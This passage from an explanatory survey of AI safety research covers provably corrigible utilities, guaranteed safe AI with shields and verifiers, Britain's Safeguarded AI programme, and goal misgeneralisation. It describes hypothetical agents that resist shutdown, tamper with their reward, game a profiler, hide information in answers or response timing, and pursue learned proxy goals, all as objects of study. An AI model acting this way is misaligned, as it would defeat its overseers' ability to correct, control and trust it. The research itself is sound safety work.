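In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposes a utility function to meet the five criteria. It has only a few terms because of the earlier lower bounds on reaching agreement. Nayebi calls the framework the first implementable one, although *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) had already claimed to construct agents that satisfy all five criteria. The 2019 paper also describes a case in which an agent provably meets the criteria but is still less corrigible than people would like.

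Nayebi first argues that no single unconstrained reward can work in every environment of a certain kind. Suppose a coding agent receives at most 1 per step for honest work and the discount factor γ is 0.9. That work is worth at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Shutdown is worth 0, so the agent resists it whenever continuing has a positive expected value. If it can also rewrite its reward to give itself 2.1 per step forever, tampering is worth 21, so it tampers instead of working honestly. The conclusion follows quickly from the premises that shutdown is worth nothing and tampering yields more than twice the best honest reward.

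Nayebi's alternative has five terms, each with a larger weight than the next. These weights satisfy the theorem's conditions if task utility lies between −1 and 1 and reversibility is all or nothing:

| Term | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 8 |
| Switch access | 0 if the expected chance of a working off switch stays the same, otherwise negative | 5 |
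| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 | 4 |
| Reversibility | 0 if other goals remain as attainable as before, otherwise −1 | 3 |
| Task | The usefulness of the outcome | 1 |

An agent that waits scores at least 8 + 0 − 4 − 3 − 1 = 0, even if everything else goes wrong, while one that acts without approval scores at most −8 + 0 + 4 + 0 + 1 = −3, so waiting is always better. Similar comparisons show that the best policy is truthful and avoids irreversible effects.

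This result doesn't depend on the person's judgement or the agent's uncertainty. That removes the weakness of the off-switch game, but it also means the self-driving car would wait for the toddler's approval. Nayebi uses the example of a person who approves everything, including a harmful action, to show that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. The theorem guarantees that people benefit in the one-step game only by assuming that they switch the agent off whenever its action looks worse than shutdown. The game also assumes that the off switch works.

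The terms are still added into one number, and their content and weights produce the deference. The positive theorems cover only games in which the agent can't rewrite its reward. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead converts any ordinary goal into one whose best policy also accepts changes to the goal, and proves that under a stated condition this doesn't reduce performance. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent learns from its rewards when to act and when to ask.

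### How errors add up

A real agent would have to learn the five terms and would plan imperfectly. Let ε_model be the largest error in its estimate of the total score, and ε_ctrl the amount by which its policy falls short of the best one. For a single decision, Nayebi proves that

P(failure) ≤ C(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model),

where failure means acting without approval, switching itself off, lying or doing something irreversible. C depends on the gaps between the weights and is 5/3 in the example. If both errors are 0.01, the chance of failure is at most 8.3 per cent.

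The paper's abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the error for every possible history. A low average error is much easier to achieve but guarantees much less, as in the case of the reward model that overrated one patch in 10,000.

Over T steps, the bound has a further factor of

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1).

With γ = 0.99, this is about 171 for 100 steps and 2.3 million for 1,000. The bound on the chance of failure therefore grows in proportion to the errors but exponentially with the length of the task. The true chance may be far lower, but as tasks get longer, the theorem soon gives no useful limit on it.

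The multi-step theorem also restricts the discount factor γ. The agent maximises the discounted sum of its scores, so breaking a rule now could raise the total if it led to better scores later. To rule this out, the theorem requires each safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible score in one step. One of those margins is smaller than the weight on reversibility, and the largest score is more than four times that weight. So 2γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/4, and γ below 1/9. Nayebi gives a looser limit of at most 1/3 and proposes clipping rewards for higher values of γ. Without clipping, the theorem covers only agents that give very little weight to scores beyond the next step.

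The multi-step guarantee of benefit to people is even weaker. It requires expected task utility to be at its maximum at every step, and even then the formula makes no allowance for error.

### What strict priorities leave out

Critics also object to the ranking itself. If one term has absolute priority, an agent that maximises expected scores will rarely consider the next. Two patches will almost never have identical predicted effects on the off switch, so the agent would choose whichever made the switch even a billionth more likely to work, however slow the program became. It would consider speed only when the higher terms tied exactly, which requires a very precise model of the future.

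Nayebi answers that the safety terms are one-step tests. The agent fully satisfies the deference term by waiting, and it checks reversibility against what would happen if it did nothing now. Several actions can pass all the tests, and the agent then uses the task term to choose among them. Only the task term covers long-term effects, so uncertainty about the distant future doesn't affect the safety terms.

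This answers the objection for an agent that applies each test separately at each step. The agent in the multi-step theorem also counts its future safety scores, which is why the theorem requires such a small γ. The weights are also finite, so a large enough gain in a lower term could outweigh a tiny loss in a higher one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for stricter utilities, in which no amount of a lower value can make up for a loss of a higher one. These would bring back the problem of exact ties.

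One critic asked whether the list should include keeping people alive, since an off switch is useless if nobody is alive to press it. Nayebi replied that developers can add this to the reversibility term as one of the goals that must remain attainable. The critic who raised the problem of ties accepted that one-step tests solve it in theory, but thought it would be hard to train an AI to treat its safety terms that way. The paper suggests signals for training each term, including factual-accuracy checks for truthfulness and an ordinary reward model for the task, but does not train an agent on them.

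## Safety specifications proved against a model of the world

The corrigibility theorems hold only if an agent has learned its safety terms accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a guarantee that does not depend on what the agent has learned or pursues. In their approach, guaranteed safe AI, the agent only proposes actions or programs. A separate gatekeeper checks each proposal and lets it through only after verifying that it meets a safety specification.

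### World model, specification and verifier

The checking system has three components:

- The world model m takes the current state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next.
- The safety specification ψ gives each policy π a number between 0 and 1 relative to m, such as the probability that π ever destroys customer data.
- The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m).

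The system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the verifier's result falls within limits that people have set, ideally through public deliberation.

The model returns a set of distributions because the odds of some events are unknown. It might assign a 2 per cent chance to a disk failing this year, but allow for any command an engineer could type next. The verifier must then show that the specification holds whatever she types.

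How much the world model must contain depends on the specification. The proofs that a faster program agrees with the original on every input needed almost no world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a related example, translating a program from one language to another. Their specification also rules out certain security flaws, so the model has to describe what an attacker can do.

They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

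| Component | Lower levels | Middle levels | Highest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, or a trained black-box simulator | Causal models, partly machine-learned, that experts test or fully audit | A proven abstraction of the laws of physics, or a specification that holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification (0–7) | None, human judges, or ordinary language that an AI interprets | Hand-written rules for a few properties, or logic that uses neural networks to recognise concepts | Comprehensive hand-written rules, or everything people want in all contexts |
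| Verifier (0–10) | None, tests, or automated searches for failures | Estimates that become correct in the limit | A sound bound or proof, ideally one short enough for people to read |

An AI rater that applies a written constitution has a level 2 specification, while a formal goal such as QACI is meant to reach roughly level 7. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A system can mix levels, for example by using an exact model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

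They also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely. Once it has, it gains nothing from further optimisation, unlike a system maximising an unbounded score. However, the specification can still be a proxy, with the usual risk of reward hacking.

### Rules about sequences of events

Many safety rules concern the order of events, which a reward for each step often cannot capture. Temporal logic, a language for such rules, adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and F means "now or at some later step". Two common patterns are "always not X" and "whenever X, eventually Y":

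G ¬(disk full)

G (fault → F old version restored)

The first formula requires that the disk never fill up. The second requires that the old version eventually return after every fault. Probabilistic versions add a number, as in "the chance that the disk ever fills is at most one in a million".

A full disk breaks the first rule immediately, but a running system never definitely breaks the second, because the old version might still come back later. Engineers therefore need a deadline, such as "within ten steps", to enforce the second rule while the system is running.

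A shield is a program that sits between an agent and its surroundings and blocks any action that could lead to a rule being broken. Suppose the coding agent speeds up a program on a live server by storing results on disk, and the rule is that the disk must never be full. In each step, the server's logs take up to 1 GB. Storing results takes another 2 GB, and cleaning up frees 5 GB at the end of the step.

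The engineers calculate the safe states by working backwards. A disk with 1 GB free does not yet break the rule, but the logs might fill it before a clean-up finishes. With 2 GB free, a clean-up finishes in time and leaves at least 6 GB. The shield therefore permits an action only if it leaves at least 2 GB in the worst case:

| Free space | Store results | Do other work | Clean up |
|---|---|---|---|
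| 5 GB or more | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 3 or 4 GB | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2 GB | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |

With 4 GB free, storing results could not fill the disk, but it might leave only 1 GB, and no action is sure to return the server from there to a safe state. Every permitted action leads to a safe state, and at least one action is permitted in every safe state. So if the server starts with at least 2 GB free, the rule holds forever in the model, even though the shield checks only one step ahead.

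Researchers can also train agents on temporal-logic objectives, but the trained agent may pursue something else. The shield works whatever the agent pursues, as long as every action passes through it. The calculation is easy in this example because one number describes the state. A real server has far too many states to list, and finding the safe ones can be the hardest part of the work.

### Proofs, bounds and estimates

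Critics have accused the approach of promising certainty. Nora Ammann, one of the framework's authors, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that guarantees come in several strengths:

| Guarantee | Example | What can still happen if the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no proof | The disk never fills | No violation |
| Sound probability bound | The chance that the disk fills within a year is at most 1 per cent | Violations, but with no more than the stated probability |
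| Convergence in the limit | An estimate approaches the true chance as the verifier keeps computing | Violations that the current estimate puts far too low |

Convergence is a weak guarantee. Suppose the disk fills in one of every 50,000 simulated years. A verifier that has simulated 1,000 years has a 98 per cent chance of having encountered no failure, in which case it would estimate the risk at zero. The estimate will eventually approach the right answer, but nobody can tell from the estimate alone how close it is. A level 8 verifier also supplies a limit on the error that remains when people stop it.

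### Loose models and backup controllers

The disk model limits log growth to 1 GB per step but does not predict how fast the logs will grow. If the limit is correct, the model is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything the real server can do, and perhaps some things it would never do. Any rule that holds for all the possibilities in the model then also holds for the server.

A model can be accurate without being sound. Ammann describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The simulation approximated the ball's contact with the paddle's soft rubber by adding three springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. But the approximation had no certified limit on its error.

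A sound shield blocks some harmless actions, and if its model is too loose, it blocks every action. If the model allowed the logs to grow by up to 10 GB per step, cleaning up 5 GB per step could not keep pace, and no amount of free space would be safe forever. The engineers would have to find a lower limit on log growth that was still true.

In the disk example, the clean-up routine acts as a backup. Ammann describes a general version called the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simpler, more conservative backup. The verifier only has to show, looking at least two steps ahead, that the backup could still return the system to safety, not that the advanced controller will always behave safely. If a proposed action would make that recovery impossible, the backup takes over.

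A runtime monitor adds protection against a mistaken model. If the logs grow by 2 GB in one step, the limit was wrong, and the monitor can hand control to the backup. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching a system off is not always safe, since a self-driving car still has to come to a stop. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it moves to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

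### When the model may be wrong

Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of harm is at most one in a million if the world model is correct, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong. If nothing limits the harm in that case, the best available bound is

P(harm) ≤ 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 ≈ 0.01.

A better proof barely changes the total, while a better model changes it a great deal:

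| Proved bound if the model is right | Chance that the model is wrong | Overall bound |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1% | 1.0001% |
| One in a billion | 1% | 1.0000001% |
| One in a million | 0.01% | 0.0101% |

A monitor and backup can help as much as a better model. If they prevent harm in 99 of every 100 cases where the model is wrong, the bound in the first row also falls to about 0.0101 per cent. But the 1 per cent and the 99 in 100 are both estimates that need supporting evidence, which a proof inside the model cannot provide.

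The risk also accumulates, as in any safety argument whose assumptions may fail at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that if the model has at most probability ε of being wrong at each step, a specification proved in the model holds in the world for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

### The critics and the reply

In an essay that Ammann quotes at length, Andrew Dickson objects that formal proofs can cover only a simplified picture of the world. He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers verified that its onboard software would run as designed but had no proof that the spacecraft would land.

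Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a similar complaint in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks that developers who use a world model still have to convince others that it matches reality, and he would prefer them to spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

Ammann accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that a sound model still supports conclusions about the world and that monitors can catch some of its errors. She adds that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, and that here they are at least stated where others can examine them. A commenter on her response, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, dismisses the idea that useful sound models are feasible. He praises runtime monitoring but calls it pointless for anyone who believes they already have a guarantee. The arithmetic gives a better reason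 for monitoring, since the proof limits harm only when the model is right and the monitor limits it otherwise. It also supports another commenter's view that "guaranteed safe" is a misleading name.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that good enough models must be possible, because an AI could cause a catastrophe by carrying out a complicated plan only if it could predict the world reliably. However, a model inside a neural network may be impossible for people to read or audit. An AI carrying out such a plan also needs to predict only the consequences of that plan, while a safety model has to cover every plan the agent might propose.

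Dickson also objects that a verifier would need detailed and complete data about the starting state of the world. Ammann answers that exact predictions need such data but limits often do not. The shield, for instance, can work without the exact amount of free space if there are known to be at least 5 GB. The limits must still be correct, and correct limits are easy to find for a disk but much harder to find for a human body.

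The dispute over DNA synthesis shows the difficulty. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed synthesis machines that provably will not make dangerous sequences. Hatfield-Dodds replied that biologists do not know what much of human genetic material does, so nobody can prove a sequence safe. Ammann suggests a conservative test that compares each protein in a virus with each protein on the surface of human cells and rejects the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and because it covers only one route to harm, another rule would be needed to stop someone making a toxin. A commenter who identifies himself as a co-author of the original proposal says they meant a simpler machine that makes only sequences on an approved list. A proof could cover that machine, but whoever compiled the list would still have to judge which sequences are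 safe.

Dickson expects guarantees to last only for short periods. Ammann replies that short guarantees can be enough if the system keeps renewing them or has a backup. The disk example supports her, because checking one step at a time protects the server indefinitely in the model. But this works only because a clean-up can always restore safety. If the agent sends customers' passwords to a stranger, no backup controller can recover them, so the shield would have to stop the agent from sending them.

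The critics also doubt that anyone can define harm precisely enough. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a starting point that compares what happened with what would otherwise have happened. An event causes harm if

- it leads to an outcome with a utility below a default level, and
- an alternative event would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose the default is 0.7, the program's value before the agent changed it. A patch that loses orders and lowers the value to 0.3 causes harm, because leaving the program alone would have been better. A patch that raises the value to 0.8 does no harm, even if another patch would have raised it to 0.9. But if the company sets the default at 0.85 because it expected a large speedup, the patch that reaches 0.8 becomes harmful. The formula gives a precise definition of harm, but people still have to decide who chooses the default and who measures the utility.

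Ammann's answer is that engineers can list the states a particular system must not enter, rather than define harm in general, and use AI tools to search for cases the list has missed. This works for a disk or a power grid, but she accepts that it is unlikely to work for chatbots, because ordinary language is too open-ended. A central complaint in the comment apparently by Hatfield-Dodds is that advocates describe narrow, well-understood systems when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but powerful general AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. Ammann hopes that many narrow applications would together cover a wide range of systems, including much critical infrastructure.

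A very capable AI could also hide something dangerous in an answer that passes every check. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give that answer or decline. This would be difficult for the coding agent, because infinitely many programs compute the same function. A weaker option is to limit how many answers the agent can choose from. An agent that selects from 1,024 approved programs can convey at most 10 bits through its selection. One commenter noted that it might still send information through the time it takes to answer.

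Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even a small language model has far too many weights for formal tools to analyze. Ammann largely agrees, but her proposal does not require proofs about the weights, because the gatekeeper checks only the model's outputs.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, set out to test these ideas with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

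The plan had separate strands for mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. Nine teams began work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford project aimed to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid. Grid operators had not adopted the kind of AI the project uses because it lacked safety guarantees.

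ARIA (2025) invited bids for a single £18 million grant for machine learning, with a deadline of 1 October. It dropped the competition in November. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that recent models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary commercial development would soon supply many of the abilities the grant was meant to produce, and that the programme would probably have chosen no winner. ARIA moved the money to the mathematical tools.

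In 2026 it also cancelled the planned second phase of applications to physical systems, but let the existing projects finish. That phase was meant to demonstrate a much less risky way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A safer form of access reduces the danger less if people can also get the same abilities without it.

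Ammann took over as director and published a new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis*, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will focus on making society more resilient. It will build open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software, and apply them first to cybersecurity. Energy, transport and medical devices remain later possibilities, but the programme ends in 2027.

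ARIA stopped both phases before their main work began, for reasons that concern the speed of AI progress and the prospects for agreement, not failed proofs. Its decisions therefore do not show that guarantees for physical systems are impossible, and the programme has not shown that they work at the scale its founders had in mind. It has moved towards software, where even Dickson accepts that verification is feasible, and it no longer counts on a demonstration to change how the world deploys AI in time.

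Safety specifications are easier to prove for software, partly because the world model can be smaller. ARIA's £20 million call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI: Cybersecurity* (2026), focuses on attacks that send data to running code. It leaves out phishing, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical leaks. ARIA estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks.

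The main obstacle has been the labour of writing proofs. Verifying the 9,300 lines of the seL4 microkernel took about 27 person-years. ARIA expects AI to reduce that work sharply, citing a 2025 benchmark in which language models wrote verified programs from formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but on 27 per cent in Lean.

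ARIA acknowledges in its call that a proof may not be enough, because the specification may be incomplete, the description of possible attacks may omit real ones, and assumptions about the underlying system may not hold. Teams will therefore build and verify software for six weeks, and an independent group will then spend a week trying to break it. The first projects were due to start in September 2026. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the original call is archived and the winners will be named in the coming months.

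In a four-week project, Google DeepMind researchers used AI agents to verify important parts of the encryption in the messaging app Signal, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*. They found no new flaws in the parts they examined. When they tried older versions with known flaws, they could not complete the proof, which suggests that the specification was strict enough to detect real mistakes.

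The project also needed a world model, here a description of the processor and operating system that run the code. AI agents wrote it, as Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* explains. They then produced 5.3 million lines of Lean to check the compiled program against this model, and flagged about 1 per cent of the codebase for human review. If the agents described a processor instruction wrongly and nobody noticed, the proof might not hold for the real processor. Even with a perfect description, the proof would not protect the messages on a stolen, unlocked phone.

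## Why training on an objective need not produce a system that pursues it

A gatekeeper protects people only from the violations it checks for. Whether the agent commits other violations depends on how training has shaped it, and a perfect objective does not determine that.

### Many policies with the same score

Training adjusts a network's parameters until its behaviour scores well in the training situations. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts describe each situation the coding agent can face, so there are 1,024 possible situations. In each one, the agent chooses between two actions, one of them right. If training covers 1,000 of these situations, about 17 million policies (2²⁴) earn a perfect score by choosing correctly in all 1,000. Only one of those policies is also right in the other 24, and the reward does not distinguish it from the others because they all earn the same. Even if the agent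 learns the right action in every training situation, what it does in the other 24 depends on the network's inductive bias, meaning which patterns it learns most easily.

Maier and colleagues use the name Objective Satisfaction Assumption for the belief that training closes this gap. Under the assumption, the trained model does as well on its stated objective, across all the situations it will meet in use, as any function could. Maier and colleagues argue that it fails for three reasons, which these invented figures for the coding agent illustrate:

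| Policy | Share of new tasks it fails |
|---|---|
| Best possible policy | 0% |
| Best network of the chosen design | 1% |
| Network that does best on the training tasks | 6% |
| Network that training actually produces | 4% |

The approximation error is 1 point, because no network of this design is perfect. The estimation error is 5 points, because the training tasks are only a sample. The optimisation error, which comes from not finding the best parameters for that sample, is −2 points. It can be negative because stopping training early can make a network worse on its training tasks but better on new ones, although the paper describes all three errors as non-negative. The total cannot be negative, so the assumption still fails for any model that falls short of the ideal.

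That conclusion is weak, because a single misclassified image violates the assumption. Most shortfalls are ordinary mistakes and involve no other goal. Estimation error matters more here because, as Maier and colleagues point out, it changes the objective that training optimises. If two goals look identical in the sample, training may instil the wrong one.

Misspecification is a separate error, a mismatch between the stated objective and what people intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to distinguish it from learning the wrong goal. A system that exploits a bad reward scores highly on that reward, while a system that has learned the wrong goal scores poorly on its reward in new situations. The agent that stored a thousand test answers had a faulty reward, but the agent that kept rewriting the profiler's top function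 while users waited for the network could have been trained on a correct one.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in deep reinforcement learning. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only reaching the coin earns a reward, so the reward matches the intended objective exactly. They trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, and then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

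Success rates alone can hide this, because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels and a baseline agent did so in 55.50 per cent. When the trained agent missed the coin, it kept moving right. The paper suggests that it may have done better than the baseline only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

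The agent might have learned to move right, or to reach the wall at the end. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall, and it kept going in all 114 cases. But the agent's critic, the part of the network that predicts future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. So the part of the agent that chose actions and the part that predicted reward had learned different substitutes for the coin.

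The researchers found similar failures in other games:

| In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese is always in the maze's upper right corner | Cheese can be anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
| The target is a yellow line | There is a red line and a yellow gem | Usually chose the gem (89% of the time) |
| Opening chests earns reward, and keys are scarce | Keys are plentiful | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

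Nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the yellow gem is a mistake only if the developers intended the agent to seek lines.

An agent can also score badly because it is incompetent. To separate the two cases, Langosco and colleagues compare how well two kinds of explanation fit its path τ through the environment:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d).

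The first sum runs over possible goals R, and the second over fixed rules d with no goal. The weights η measure how plausible each goal or rule is in advance. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the test and, on average, p_agent is larger than p_device. In a small grid, the probability that a path came from a goal-directed agent was above 99.9 per cent for a path leading straight to the goal's old location, and about 7 per cent for one that wandered until it met a familiar route. The researchers scripted these paths, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

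More varied training often helps. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them everywhere. The maze agent needed more variety, and kept relying on location until the region containing the cheese was quite large.

Developers can also make rare situations count for more in training. Suppose the coin is somewhere else in one training level out of 1,000, and an agent that always runs right misses it there. Its average score is 9.99 instead of 10, so training does little to change its behavior. But on that level it scores 0 when it could have scored 10, a regret of 10. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that aims to minimize the largest regret on any level. The paper also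 measures how well failing agents do on the proxy goal, and finds that they can still pursue it competently. The method still needs training levels in which the two goals call for different behavior, so someone has to think of moving the coin, or of generating levels varied enough to move it.

### Language models and agents

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still illustrates goal misgeneralisation with the coin example. Clean examples are harder to construct in language models, because their training is so broad that it is difficult to say which goals it did not rule out. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an early example in which Gopher, a DeepMind model, learned to ask for the values of unknown variables in an arithmetic expression. When an expression had no unknowns, Gopher asked a redundant question anyway.

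*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) uses a design closer to CoinRun's. The researchers trained language models on questions whose correct answer was always option A. The reward was therefore correct for every training question, but the models learned to choose by position. Their written reasoning also became less consistent with the answers they selected, so a person who read only the reasoning could miss the reason for the choice. Further training without the bias reversed the change, though unevenly. The researchers set out to produce this failure, so the result shows that it can happen in language models but not how often ordinary training causes it.

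Narrow training can also have much broader effects. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) relates goal misgeneralisation to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of data, such as harmful advice or reward hacking, becomes misaligned in many other areas. Anthropic's experiment with 80 hackable environments involved both a faulty reward and this broader misalignment.

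*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that over a long task, a small difference between the intended and learned objectives can affect many of an agent's actions before anyone detects it. Developers can use process reward models, which score each intermediate step instead of only the result. The survey finds that these models help when steps can be checked one at a time, mostly in mathematics, but it finds no evidence that they detect an agent pursuing the wrong goal over a long task. The agent that relied on the profiler would be hard to catch this way, because each of its rewrites could be correct and make a function faster. Only the program's total running time would show that users were no better off.

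### Learned optimisation

An agent can misgeneralise through habit alone. Hubinger and colleagues described a more worrying possibility, in which the trained system searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own. They called such a system a mesa-optimiser and its goal a mesa-objective. The argument has five steps:

1. A trained network can itself be an optimiser. It may search through possible outputs or plans for the one that scores best by a criterion encoded in its parameters.
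2. Training on varied tasks may favour such networks, because a network cannot store a response for every situation, whereas a search can find one when needed.
3. Developers control the training objective, but they cannot directly set the criterion inside the network.
4. Training selects parameters θ by how well the resulting policy π_θ scores on the training objective. The mesa-objective affects that score only through the policy's behaviour.
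5. Training may therefore keep any mesa-objective that leads to good behaviour in the training situations, including one that leads to bad behaviour elsewhere.

Suppose the coding agent that relied on the profiler considers several patches internally and picks the one that most reduces the profiler's top entry. On an unfamiliar program, it could search just as skilfully and might find patches no engineer had anticipated, such as moving the slow work to a process the profiler does not measure. Langosco and colleagues add that learned optimisation could lead to deception even in familiar situations. Even a mesa-optimiser with the correct goal could pursue it by unwanted means. For example, a system built to predict accurately could act to make its own predictions come true.

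The first two steps are claims about what networks learn, and the evidence for them is limited. Maier and colleagues cite research in which networks learned optimisation algorithms that run while the network is in use. These algorithms help a model learn from examples in its prompt, which is very different from planning towards a lasting goal. The CoinRun results do not show such planning either, because an agent could behave as the researchers observed by following a simple habit of running right and jumping over obstacles. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. The disagreement between the agent and its critic also makes it hard to say that the network as a whole had one goal.

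The third step is weaker for agents that write out their plans, because developers can read those plans and train on them. But the experiment with option A suggests that the written reasoning may not determine the action.

The conclusion is only about what training permits. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a lemma that if a training environment does not distinguish the intended goal from a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the other goal in new situations. The lemma does not establish how likely this is. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to favour proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that provide reward more often. But for a language model that has already learned from text what engineers want, "make the program faster" may be as easy to learn as "shrink the top entry".

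### When no fixed amount of experience is enough

Even a learner that tries to satisfy exactly the right rule can fail, because it does not know its environment. Suppose the coding agent manages a server whose data must never become corrupted. In temporal logic, the rule is

G ¬(data corrupted).

The server uses storage routine A. At any step the agent can keep A or switch permanently to routine B. One routine is flawless, and the other corrupts the data with probability p at every step. The agent doesn't know which is which. These are the chances that the data stay intact forever:

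| | B is faulty | A is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Keep A forever | 1 | 0 |
| Switch to B at once | 0 | 1 |

The value of p does not appear in the table because a fault that can occur at every step will eventually occur, however small p is. If p is one in a million, each routine's chance of failure differs by only one in a million between the two cases, yet the best policy in one case is certain to fail in the other.

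Testing may not reveal the difference. After 10,000 test steps with the faulty routine, there is a 99 per cent chance that nothing has gone wrong. An agent that has seen no fault has the same information in both cases, so in at least one of them it has no more than an even chance of settling on a good policy. After N steps, the chance of having seen no fault is at least (1 − p)^N. To keep the risk of a bad policy at or below δ, the agent therefore needs ½(1 − p)^N ≤ δ, or

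N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p).

With δ at 5 per cent, this is about 2,300 steps if p is one in a thousand, 2.3 million if p is one in a million, and 2.3 billion if p is one in a billion. The agent has no access to p, so it cannot determine when it has tested enough.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar pair of environments to prove that no learning algorithm can offer the standard finite-sample guarantee for safety rules in general. To meet that guarantee, the algorithm must find a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ in any environment. The amount of experience it needs may depend on ε, δ and the size of the environment, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities.

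Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) show in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that such a guarantee is possible for exactly the finitary temporal-logic formulas, those whose truth is always settled within some fixed number of steps. "The data stay intact for 1,000 steps" is finitary, but "the data always stay intact" and "the task eventually finishes" are not. They also tested existing algorithms on a small example. As they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001, the experience needed for a 90 per cent chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply.

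Several restrictions restore a guarantee, each at a price:

| Restriction | Effect in the storage example | Price |
|---|---|---|
| The rule covers only 1,000 steps | With p at one in a million, the wrong routine fails 0.1% of the time | The rule ignores later corruption |
| Rewards are discounted, with γ = 0.99 | The wrong routine scores 0.9999 and the right one 1 | Late corruption hardly counts |
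| Any possible fault has a probability of at least 0.001 per step | About 3,000 test steps with one routine identify the faulty one with 95% confidence | Engineers must know the minimum |
| The agent knows which transitions are possible | It avoids the routine that can fail, whatever p is | Engineers must know the environment's structure |

The finite horizon works because any fault rare enough to escape testing has little effect. Over 1,000 steps, the wrong routine lowers performance by more than 1 percentage point only if p is above about one in 100,000. Roughly 300,000 test steps give a 95 per cent chance of finding a fault that common.

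Discounting works for a similar reason, since small errors in the estimated probabilities cause only small losses. But it does not preserve the original rule. An agent can get a discounted score of 0.9999 out of 1 and still be certain to corrupt the data eventually. Alur and colleagues study translations from safety rules to discounted rewards that take at most one step in the real environment for each step in the translated one. They prove more generally that no such translation can ensure that nearly the best score means nearly the best chance of satisfying the rule.

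The theorems concern the worst environment an agent could face. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms for temporal-logic objectives have worked well in practice and suggest that realistic environments may have structure that makes learning possible. A developer who wants a guarantee still has to identify that structure and check that the environment has it, as with the limits behind the disk shield.

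### Repairing known failures and testing new models

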